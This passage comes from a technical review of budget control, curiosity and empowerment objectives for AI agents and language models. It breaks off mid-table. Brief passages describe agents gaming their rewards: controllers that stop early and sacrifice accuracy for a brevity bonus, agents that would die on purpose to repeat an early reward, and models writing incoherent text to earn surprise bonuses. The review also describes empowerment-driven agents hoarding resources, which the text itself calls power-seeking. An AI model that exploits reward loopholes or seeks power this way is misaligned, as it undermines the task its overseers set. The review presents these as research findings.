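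The average score fell from 0.10 when the token allocations were advisory to −0.60 when they were binding, and the share of attainable value that the plans missed rose from 50 to 88 per cent. The models' main error was in forecasting their own token use. Giving every chosen problem an equal share of the budget, while keeping the model's selection and order, recovered 57 per cent of the gap between the two scores. Even among pools containing only problems that the model had already solved, the binding score was negative in 66 of 71.

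The binding test is harsher than real use. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored each allocation against the length of the model's earlier answer, so a model could not earn credit by writing a shorter one. They also compared the binding scores with a random order without binding allocations, which made negative scores more likely. Neither point explains why equal shares beat the models' own allocations. Evidently, a model can adapt its method to a problem without being able to forecast how much computation it will need.

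### Controllers that watch the work

An external controller can avoid the forecast by monitoring the reasoning as it unfolds. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to supervise a separate reasoning model whose parameters stayed fixed. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller lets the reasoner continue or adds a short prompt to be more concise, skip ahead or conclude. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the reasoner, the controller raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 4.7 percentage points and shortened the output by 53.3 per cent. Without further training, it also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.9 points and shortened its output by 50.3 per cent.

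Larger general-purpose models are good at solving problems but were worse than MetaCtrl at judging when the DeepSeek model had reasoned enough. On AMC, a set of mathematics contest problems, the DeepSeek model scored 73.5 per cent alone, 74.7 with MetaCtrl as its controller, and 53.0 with GPT-5.6-Luna, which more often cut short the reasoning on hard problems.

MetaCtrl works within one answer. An agent that uses tools over many steps must also save effort for later steps, and in *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an external controller for such agents. In most of their tests on application and memory tasks, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds, with a limit of either 128 or 1,024 tokens per round. Always choosing the larger limit could use up the budget in eight rounds.

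To learn when the larger allowance is worth using, Yan and colleagues restored the same moment of a task twice, gave the agent 128 tokens in one copy and 1,024 in the other, and ran both to the end. A controller with fewer than 5,000 trainable parameters learned to predict how the two runs would differ in final quality and total processing. In use, it subtracts a charge from the predicted benefit, and this charge rises as the remaining budget shrinks. The extra 896 tokens are 11 per cent of a full budget but 44 per cent of the last 2,048 tokens, so the same predicted benefit may justify them early in a task but not later.

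| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector memory | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Recursive-summary memory | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On the programming problems, PORA used about half as many tokens as the agent that always reasoned at length. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the training comparisons so that they no longer matched their situations, PORA solved 83 of the 126 problems instead of 93, so the learned estimate contributes to PORA's performance. On vector memory, halving the penalty for resource use cut success to 72.9 per cent, and doubling it cut success to 76.1 per cent.

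PORA's much larger leads over rival systems are weak evidence that regulation helps. On key-value memory, it beat the best rival by 32.9 points, but the same agent with a fixed short allowance was already 29.7 points ahead. The controllers for application and memory tasks learned from at most two dozen comparisons each, and every kind of task needed its own controller.

Deciding what an agent should do next also uses computation, so Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, counted a controller's calls against the same budget as the work it directed. On a test of rebuilding programs, with up to 1,200 model calls, an agent using GPT-5.5 scored 71.5 per cent with a separate controller that weighed its options in stages, and 63.7 per cent when it chose each action in a single call. With small budgets, the extra deliberation could lower the score, as metareasoning theory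 predicts.

### Learning to do too little

An agent penalized too heavily for using resources learns to give up early. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this in MetaCtrl by giving the bonus for brevity only to correct answers and penalizing all wrong answers equally, regardless of length. The bonus can still give a less accurate policy a higher total reward.

Let a correct answer earn c, a wrong one cost w, and the shortest correct answer earn a bonus of λ on top. Suppose that full reasoning succeeds with probability p and earns no bonus, while stopping early succeeds with a lower probability q and earns all of it. Stopping early then pays whenever

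q > p × (c + w)/(c + w + λ)

With Wen and colleagues' usual values (c = 1, w = 1, λ = 0.5), the controller gains by stopping early as long as it gives up less than a fifth of its chance of being right. Doubling the bonus raises this to a third. Their results for five reward settings on the AMC problems follow the calculation closely:

| c | w | λ | Share of success worth giving up | Accuracy | Tokens |
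|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14% | 77.6% | 4,162 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 17% | 76.1% | 3,175 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 74.7% | 3,036 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 71.1% | 2,545 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 59.0% | 2,053 |

The lengths fell in the same order on all five benchmarks, but accuracy did not always follow. The bottom setting used 72 per cent fewer tokens than the reasoner alone, but accuracy fell from 73.5 to 59.0 per cent, a loss that measuring only savings would miss.

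Early stopping can also reinforce itself, because an agent that gives up on hard problems gets no evidence about whether more effort would have been worthwhile. It therefore can't correct its low estimate of that effort's value. PORA's training avoids this by running both the option that uses more resources and the one that uses fewer from each chosen moment.

### One budget for looking, acting and thinking

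These language-model systems charge for reasoning on tasks that people set. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) instead proposes curiosity-driven agents whose reward at each step is their learning progress minus separate charges for observation, physical action, computation and memory.

The proposed testbed is a grid world with a hidden state, which the agent sees one patch at a time. At each step the agent can observe another patch, act on the world or deliberate, and every token it takes in or produces draws on a limited budget. Observing another patch leaves fewer tokens for working out what the previous ones mean. Csaky would compare an agent that learns how to divide its budget with agents that follow fixed schedules and have the same total budget. If the learned division did no better than a well-tuned schedule, the overhead of control would have cancelled its benefit. PORA's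 comparisons with fixed allowances partly test this idea, with mostly favourable results.

Csaky also predicts that charges alone could push an agent to understand its world, even without a reward for learning, because an agent that predicts well is charged for fewer mistakes and less relearning. This assumes that the agent cannot stop interacting. Csaky accepts that the hypothesis would fail if higher charges made behaviour collapse without improving the agent's predictions, and has not yet tested it experimentally.

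## Curiosity: rewarding surprise, novelty and learning

A curiosity signal rewards novelty, surprise or learning, so unlike a penalty for using resources, it gives an agent a reason to enter an unmapped corridor.

The main argument for making curiosity the central signal is that success is often too rare to learn from. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with 14 possible actions may need to pick a particular one 12 times in a row to make a long jump. If it picked at random, it would manage this about once in 57 trillion attempts, and until then it would learn nothing from a reward for success. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, add that curiosity lets an agent acquire skills before anyone knows what they will be for, as a three-year-old does in a playground. Choosing a formula for curiosity is difficult because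 several obvious ones can trap the agent.

### Surprise and the unpredictable screen

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. If a world model f predicts the next state from the current state and action, the reward is

r = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

An agent that maximises this reward goes wherever its predictions are worst. At first, the mapping robot predicts poorly almost everywhere, so it could go almost anywhere. As its model of one corridor improves, its prediction errors there shrink and it moves on.

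Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, produced this progression in a simulated playroom. Their agent had a second network that learned to predict the world model's error for each possible action, and the agent favoured the actions with the largest predicted errors. It first learned to predict the effects of its own movement. Once those became easy to predict, it turned to objects and eventually gathered them together.

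The method fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot finds a machine that tosses a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Once the robot can predict the rest of the building more accurately than that, it will watch the coin forever. Schmidhuber's example was a television screen showing white noise, and researchers now call this failure the noisy-TV problem.

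### Counting visits

A novelty signal can avoid the problem with the coin by counting how often the agent has been in each state instead of using predictions. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two common versions, 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. An agent that maximises either one keeps heading for the states it has visited least. The bonus for watching the coin soon shrinks, and after 10,000 sightings of each face the second formula gives only 0.01.

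A screen showing random images can still trap an agent that is rewarded for novelty. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show more than 10³⁰ different images, so nearly every one would be new and earn the full bonus. Ordinary camera images cause a milder version of this problem, because a moving robot seldom receives exactly the same image twice. Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, address this by treating an unseen image as partly familiar if it resembles earlier ones. Berlyne's idea of novelty was broader. According to Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), he held that novelty depends on how often and how recently someone has met a thing, and on how similar it is to things met before.

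Novelty also does not reliably indicate learning. A robot rewarded for visiting new places earns a bonus in each of a hundred identical offices, although nothing after the first office is surprising.

### Information gain

Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns a probability p(z|h) to each possible state z of the world, given its history h, and a new observation o changes these probabilities to q(z|o,h). Its reward is

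IG = Σ q(z|o,h) log [q(z|o,h)/p(z|h)]

Belikov uses a standard identity to explain why this can help with noise:

H(O|h) = E[H(O|z,h)] + I(O;Z|h)

The left side is the agent's total uncertainty about its next observation. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world, and the second is how much it can learn about that state from the observation. A reward for prediction error includes both terms, while information gain includes only the second. A robot with a perfect sensor gets 1 bit of reward for its first reading of a map cell with two equally likely states, and none for a second reading.

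Whether the agent gets stuck on noise depends on what it counts as the state of the world. Belikov points out that if the state includes the face a fair die lands on, every throw yields ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits. An agent rewarded for that information could throw dice forever. It does better if its beliefs are about something lasting, such as whether a coin is biased. If it starts out considering every bias equally likely, the first toss yields about 0.28 bits about the bias on average. After 100 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the next toss yields about 0.007 bits.

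### Learning progress

Keeping a probability for every possible world is impractical for most agents. Learning progress needs only a record of errors, and the reward is the amount by which they fall:

LP = earlier error − later error

Schmidhuber also proposed this measure in 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed it for robots in 2007. Ady, Shariff and colleagues describe the result as a robot dog that shifted its own attention to progressively harder situations (*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, 2022).

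Suppose the mapping robot can watch either the coin or a lamp that flashes in a regular pattern. The probability it assigns to what the lamp actually does next rises by 0.1 each round, from 0.5 to 1.

| Round | Lamp: squared error | Lamp: progress | Coin: squared error | Coin: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
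| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

The robot watches the lamp until it has learned the pattern, then leaves. Like the homeostatic reward, this reward is for a fall in a quantity, here the robot's error, so the total is limited. The robot can get at most 0.25 from the lamp, which is its starting error, whereas an error-seeking robot gets 0.25 from every coin toss.

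The result depends on how the agent measures progress. Belikov suggests approximating it by comparing the old and new models' errors on the same observation, but the agent can then be rewarded again for watching a fair coin being tossed. If the forecast for heads is 0.5, the coin lands heads and the model moves its forecast to 0.6, the squared error for that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The agent receives a reward of 0.09 for progress, yet its expected error on the next toss has risen to 0.26. To avoid this, it has to measure progress on new tosses. Even then, progress is zero for a pattern that the agent has not begun to learn, so a hard but learnable subject can look just like noise.

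In 2017, Pathak and colleagues saw no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues considered that methods for measuring it needed too much computation to scale up. Both groups went back to rewarding prediction error, but changed what the agent has to predict.

### The curiosity module

Pathak and colleagues divide what an agent sees into three groups. It can control some things. Others are beyond its control but affect it, such as a car with another driver. The rest do neither, like leaves moving in a breeze, and these should earn no curiosity. The curiosity module tries to filter them out:

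1. An encoder network turns each image s into a list of features, φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task also shapes the encoder, so the features retain whatever helps to identify the agent's actions.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
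4. The agent receives a reward of (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η sets the size of the bonus.

The leaves carry no information about the agent's actions, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them, and their movement produces no reward. But this filter can remove too much or too little. Another driver's car may carry just as little information about the agent's last action, so the encoder may drop it even though it matters. If the agent tosses a coin, the coin's new position helps identify the action, so the random outcome may remain in the features.

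Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze from the game *Doom*, where the agent earned a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. The maze had nine rooms, and the best route from the farthest one took about 350 steps. They found that the curiosity reward was crucial at this distance. In *Super Mario Bros.*, agents trained on curiosity alone, with no reward from the game, crossed a substantial part of the first level and then explored later levels faster than agents starting from scratch.

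### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues removed the randomness from the prediction problem itself:

1. A target network, whose random weights never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers.
3. The agent receives a reward of ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², the predictor's squared error.

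The numbers have no meaning, but the predictor becomes more accurate on observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

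With the coin, the predictor learns the correct output for heads and for tails, so the bonus fades even though the next toss remains unpredictable. White noise is harder because the predictor has to generalise over a practically endless supply of images. The method is in effect a visit count shared across similar states, and it doesn't require the predictor to learn what actions do.

Burda and colleagues also let the curiosity return continue past "game over", so that it included rewards from later games. If the return stopped when the game ended, an agent attempting a risky jump towards a possible secret room could lose all its future curiosity rewards. When it continues, a failed jump only sends the agent back through familiar rooms. They still ended the return from the game's own rewards at "game over", because otherwise the agent might collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

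Burda and colleagues' main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With curiosity alone, their agents consistently found more than half, and one run reached 21. With the game's rewards added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. It was the first to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the internal state.

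Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, has since surpassed these results. It returns the agent directly to a promising state it has already reached, so the agent can explore from there without rediscovering the route. Random network distillation is still a standard baseline. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, compares it with rewards written by a language model. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same prediction error as a penalty instead of a bonus. When a system chooses the best of several answers from a language model, an unfamiliar answer may have a misleadingly high score, so the penalty lowers it.

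### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model that learns mathematics by trial and error usually receives a reward only for a correct final answer, and it tends to settle early on a few approaches. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to prevent this by rewarding unusual reasoning. They converted each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, assigned it to a cell in a grid, and gave a reward if few earlier chains had landed in that cell. Most chains fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could hardly distinguish them.

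They then used the model's surprise at its own answer. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. This differs from rewarding entropy, which *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds to the training signal. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever it picks. Its surprise is 0.15 bits for the likely token and 3.32 bits for the unlikely one. Among correct answers, Dai and colleagues' bonus therefore favours the unusual ones, and among wrong answers, the confident ones fare worst.

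Without a limit, the model could earn the bonus by writing strange text. Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction 1/κ of the size of the original reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and κ is 4, no amount of strangeness can raise a wrong answer above −0.75. They also tested several ways of reducing the bonus during training, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Bonus during training | Average on four mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts |
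|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decline | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

A permanent bonus brought no average gain, which suggests that surprise helped the model find solutions but hindered it afterwards. The largest gain, 6.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, amounts to only about two problems, since that pair of mathematics competition papers has 30 in total.

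Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, made counting work with a different measure of similarity. They averaged the model's internal activations over an answer to obtain a list of numbers h, and compared it with the lists h₁, h₂, … from other answers to the same question:

bonus = hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Suppose that λ is 1 and every list has length 1. If the model has already produced n identical answers, another one earns 1/(1 + n), while an answer whose list points at right angles to theirs still earns 1. The formula behaves like a visit count without a grid. Its success suggests that the fault lay in Dai and colleagues' grid or choice of features, not in the idea of counting.

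With this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as the same model with standard training solved in 256. Standard training had also made the model worse than the original when both were given many attempts, and the bonus eliminated this loss. The bonus helps by widening the range of solutions the model can reach. With fewer than 64 attempts, a rival method that rewards unlikely correct answers did slightly better on AIME 2024.

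These results don't establish which bonus is best. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) found no study that compared the bonuses on a shared benchmark. It also warns that bonuses for unlikely tokens reward odd wording as if it were useful exploration, since incoherent text scores well on surprise.

### Specific curiosity

A more basic objection is that none of these bonuses is really curiosity. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that rewarding an agent for reaching a surprising place encourages it to return there. Curious people go somewhere else to find the answer. For example, someone who sees part of a message on a mug turns the mug around to read the rest.

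Psychologists following Berlyne call this specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, as opposed to a general search for stimulation. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity*, Ady and colleagues illustrate it with a reader who finishes a novel and goes back to the bookshop for another instead of rereading the same one. The reader finds new questions at the shop and answers them by reading the books, so a curious agent should similarly learn to value places where it finds new questions. It should also head directly for an answer and lose interest once it has found one.

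Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with these three properties and placed it in an 11-by-11 grid. Each visit to the central cell made the agent "curious" about one of nine target cells, chosen at random. A temporary set of values, negative everywhere except at the target, led the agent there and then vanished. The learning rule raised a second, lasting set of values wherever the temporary ones were negative. After 5,000 steps, the central cell had the highest lasting value and the targets had gained little, so the agent had learned to seek out the place that made it curious.

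The programmers chose which cell would arouse curiosity and what would satisfy it, so the agent does not have to recognise a gap in its own knowledge, which is the hardest step. The result also resembles the noisy-TV problem, because the agent keeps returning to a central cell that generates random questions whose answers teach it nothing about its world. A fair coin would have the same effect, since each toss creates a new question and answers it.

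Rewarding information gain answers much of the objection if the agent plans ahead. Suppose the mapping robot passes a closed door that is equally likely to lead to an office or a cupboard. Looking at the door again yields 0 bits, while driving round to look through a window yields 1 bit. A robot that uses its world model to maximise expected information gain goes to the window once and never goes back for the same information. It also values places where it tends to find new questions it can answer, because its return includes the information it will gain later.

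An agent that learns only from past rewards does worse with the same signal. Suppose that after each visit it moves its estimate of a place's value halfway towards the latest reward. The first look through the window raises the window's value from 0 to 0.5, and further looks, which earn nothing, lower it to 0.25 and then 0.125. The agent keeps returning to the window, where it has nothing left to learn, until the window's value falls below those of the alternatives. Ady and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against agents that learn from bonuses without planning. However, information gain still gives the same reward for a bit about the dust on the floor as for a bit about the location of the dock.

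### Curiosity about the world or about one's own words

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to the language-model bonuses. Dai and colleagues' signal measures how unusual the model's own answer is, so it can rise without the model learning anything about its environment. The paper calls an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions it expects to improve them further, and retains the improvement when the text it learned from is no longer in its context. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. This standard is demanding, and random network distillation would fail the first condition because its predictor only copies another network's output.

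Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions already improve as it reads the results of its actions, but they argue that current agents do not choose actions in order to improve their predictions. They propose a test in which an agent chooses between actions that are about equally useful for its task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and this preference should disappear when researchers switch off its intrinsic signal.

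Some recent systems come closer to the standard. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as results arrive and chooses actions using intrinsic signals alone. Of these signals, prediction error worked best, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures how much an experiment on real data changes a language model's belief in a hypothesis, and rewards its search when the change is large. This reward is a form of information gain.

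Agents trained only on task success don't seem to acquire this kind of curiosity. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned two tasks that required gathering information. The model's reward rose, but its choice of informative actions levelled off or got worse. Those actions brought little extra reward because the model often failed to update its beliefs with what it found. A bonus for informative questions would therefore fix only part of the problem, since the agent must also use the answers.

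## Control: keeping future options open

Once the mapping robot can predict everything in its building, a curiosity signal no longer favors any room. A control signal still favors some places, because it rewards the robot for being where its actions can reliably lead to many different outcomes. A junction of corridors scores higher than a dead end, however familiar both are. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that curiosity depends on what the agent has already experienced, while control depends only on the futures open to it now.

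The main argument for seeking control is that options help with almost any purpose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, begin with the board game Othello, in which players do better on average if they keep more moves available. Similarly, they argue, sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach other places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They also argue that evolution needs such a signal, because an animal can't learn from a fatal mistake and populations are often too small to learn quickly from deaths.

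Salge and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions have random effects or no effect, and that being stuck in one can harm their mental health. In a control task, people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had already stated the idea as a maxim: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

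These examples show that options are often useful, but not that organisms measure them. A bacterium would benefit from sugar even if it had nowhere to go.

### Measuring control

Counting the available actions is not enough, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat actions as messages that the agent sends through a noisy channel to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

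E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all probabilities p(a) of the actions

Here s is the current state, A the action and S′ the next state as the agent senses it. Empowerment therefore includes only effects that the agent can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the effect. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism".

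This mutual information is the variety of next states minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so empowerment is high only where outcomes are both varied and predictable from the action. This protects the agent from the noisy TV problem, because a robot whose actions have no effect on a screen gets 0 bits from watching it. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, a 2025 study of how children and adults learn about causes, points out that empowerment directs an agent to the relations it can control best.

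The robot has 2 bits of empowerment in an open cell. In a corner, two of its four moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it has only three possible next positions. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. If it chose the two blocked moves less often, so that each position had a probability of one third, the mutual information would reach its maximum of log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits). In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

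The probabilities that give this maximum are hypothetical. An agent that seeks empowerment works out what it *could* do from each state and moves to the state where its empowerment is highest, but it need not do any of those things once there. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compare this to a hiker who climbs to a peak with many trails and stays there. They use "potential empowerment" for the control available at the peak and "effective empowerment" for the amount of control the hiker exercises by walking down a chosen trail.

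### Looking further ahead

An agent that considers one action at a time can miss control that depends on a combination of actions. Belikov gives an example with two possible actions, 0 and 1. A screen shows 0 at the start and after the first action. After the second action, it shows 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match (their "exclusive or").

The first action changes nothing visible, so its empowerment is zero. For an agent without memory, the second action also has zero empowerment if the first was equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the screen is then equally likely to show either number whatever the agent does next. But an agent that chooses both actions together can control which number appears, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit, although the two one-step values add up to zero.

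The remedy is to replace the single action with a sequence of k actions and measure the state at the end. With four possible moves, however, there are more than a million ten-step sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes empowerment exactly in a small world with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding the capacity of a channel. The algorithm has to be run separately for each state, because the answer for one state doesn't help compute the answers for its neighbours.

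A longer horizon can also change which places score highest. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues divided a grid into two halves joined by a narrow door. With a discount rate of 0.95, empowerment was highest around the door, where going left or right most affects where the agent ends up. With a rate of 0.5, the middle of each half could score highest. In another grid, the agent fetched a key that opened further areas before going to the middle of the room.

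### Estimating control from experience

Most agents cannot list every state and action, so they estimate their control from experience. A common method uses an inverse model like the one in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, and Belikov turns its guess at the action into a reward:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

The first probability, q, is what the inverse model assigns to the action the agent took. The second, π, is what the policy assigned to that action beforehand. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict in advance but is easy to identify from its effect.

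Suppose the robot chooses its four moves equally often in an open cell. If the inverse model gives the correct move a probability of 0.9 each time, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.85 bits. With a perfect inverse model, it is 2 bits. On the icy floor, where the robot slides at random, the best the model can do is give each move a probability of 0.25, so the reward is zero.

The average reward is a lower bound on empowerment. It falls below the true value when the inverse model is imperfect or the policy does not choose its actions in the best proportions. For example, a robot in the corner that chooses all four moves equally often averages 1.5 bits even with a perfect model, slightly less than its true empowerment of 1.58 bits.

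A forward model could serve the same purpose, but it would have to represent every possible next state, which is hard when states are camera images. In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) instead measured how widely the model's predictions spread under random actions and subtracted its prediction error for the action the agent chose. This takes little compute, but it skips the search for the best action probabilities. They acknowledge that this omission could matter when some places are noisier than others.

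Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimated empowerment from recordings of other agents, without running new trials. In a simulated maze, their estimate peaked at junctions, fell in dead ends, and dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters with random exits. It also fell when a robot arm lifted a block, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it. The true values are too hard to compute in these environments, so Garg and colleagues could check their estimates only against their expectations.

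### From single actions to whole skills

Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole behaviours. In the best-known method, *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), the agent draws a skill number z at the start of each run and gives it to its policy, which then acts on it throughout. A classifier tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits, and the reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

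This is the inverse-model reward with a skill in place of an action. The method also rewards varied actions within each skill, so a skill has to be recognisable from where it takes the agent. With four skills, the mapping robot might learn to use each one to visit a different wing of the building.

It might also learn much less. Belikov imagines an agent that starts in the centre of a circle and can see its exact position. It can divide the circle into thin wedges, one per skill, and step just far enough into each for the classifier to tell them apart. Adding more skills may only make the wedges thinner. The objective also doesn't specify how to combine skills to reach a goal, and it discourages learning two skills that reach the same place by different routes.

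An agent that learns skills from only one starting state has no reason to look for a better starting state. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training two policies together. One policy learns skills, and how easily those skills can be told apart when started from a given state provides a lower bound on that state's empowerment. The other policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to move to states from which many skills will work. In each run, it acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over.

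In a simulated arena, a four-legged "ant" walked to the centre, and from there its skills took it in all directions. When Ji and colleagues counted only a ball's position as an outcome, the ant went to the ball instead and used its skills to kick it in different directions. They also tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on *Minecraft*. After a billion steps, the agents unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic exploration method. The agents gathered wood, built crafting tables and made tools. Early in training, some enclosed themselves in a "house" of plants and tables.

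The agents also avoided or killed enemies without being rewarded for survival, because a dead agent can't control anything. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make anything complex. An agent that gathers resources to gain control is seeking power in the ordinary sense. Some researchers have machines increase a person's empowerment instead of their own.

These results depended partly on human judgement. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise raise its empowerment by learning to set them precisely, for instance with a skill that lowered its own health. Klyubin and colleagues had proposed empowerment as a universal measure that needs no redesign for each task, but in practice someone still has to decide which variables are worth controlling.

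### Does control help with later tasks?

If options are useful for almost any purpose, an agent in a state with high empowerment should do well when it later receives a task. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a limited version of this. If the world has discrete states and rewards are random and favour no state, the average reward from picking the best available skill is at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between skills and outcomes.

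This guarantees a minimum but does not rank states correctly. Suppose one junction leads to two rooms, and the robot always reaches the room it chooses. A second junction leads to three other rooms, and the robot reaches its chosen room eight times in ten and otherwise ends up in either of the other two with equal probability. Empowerment is 1 bit at the first junction and about 0.66 bits at the second. Each room's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A robot that sees the rewards and chooses the best room earns about 0.56 on average at the first junction and 0.59 at the second. The extra room adds more reward than the lower reliability removes, so the second junction is better even though its empowerment is lower.

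The guarantee fails altogether when states vary continuously. An agent's sensors might distinguish thousands of skills that all end within a millimetre of one another. The agent would then have very high empowerment, but every skill would earn almost the same reward on any task where reward changes smoothly with position. The guarantee also fails if the rewards depend on things the agent cannot control.

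Garg and colleagues tested the practical benefit of empowerment by adding a bonus for it to agents learning to reach goals. Because a plain bonus can keep an agent from leaving a junction, they based the bonus on the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a route, so that moving on had no penalty. Agents with the bonus learned faster and performed better in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, and about the same in the other four. Control is therefore useful for guiding exploration, but it can't adequately replace knowledge of the task.

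### Variety of paths instead of control

Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, who wrote *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, favour an agent that uses its options. Under their maximum occupancy principle, it should follow as wide a variety of future action and state paths as possible. The value of a state is

V(s) = E Σₜ γᵗ [H(action | sₜ) + αH(next state | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy rewards varied actions. The second measures how unpredictable their results are, and α sets whether this unpredictability raises or lowers a state's value. A natural choice is α = 1, while a negative α approximates empowerment. The table shows the difference on the three floors of the robot's building, giving the value of a single step, in bits, when the robot chooses its four moves equally often.

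| Floor | Path variety, α = 1 | Path variety, α = −1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
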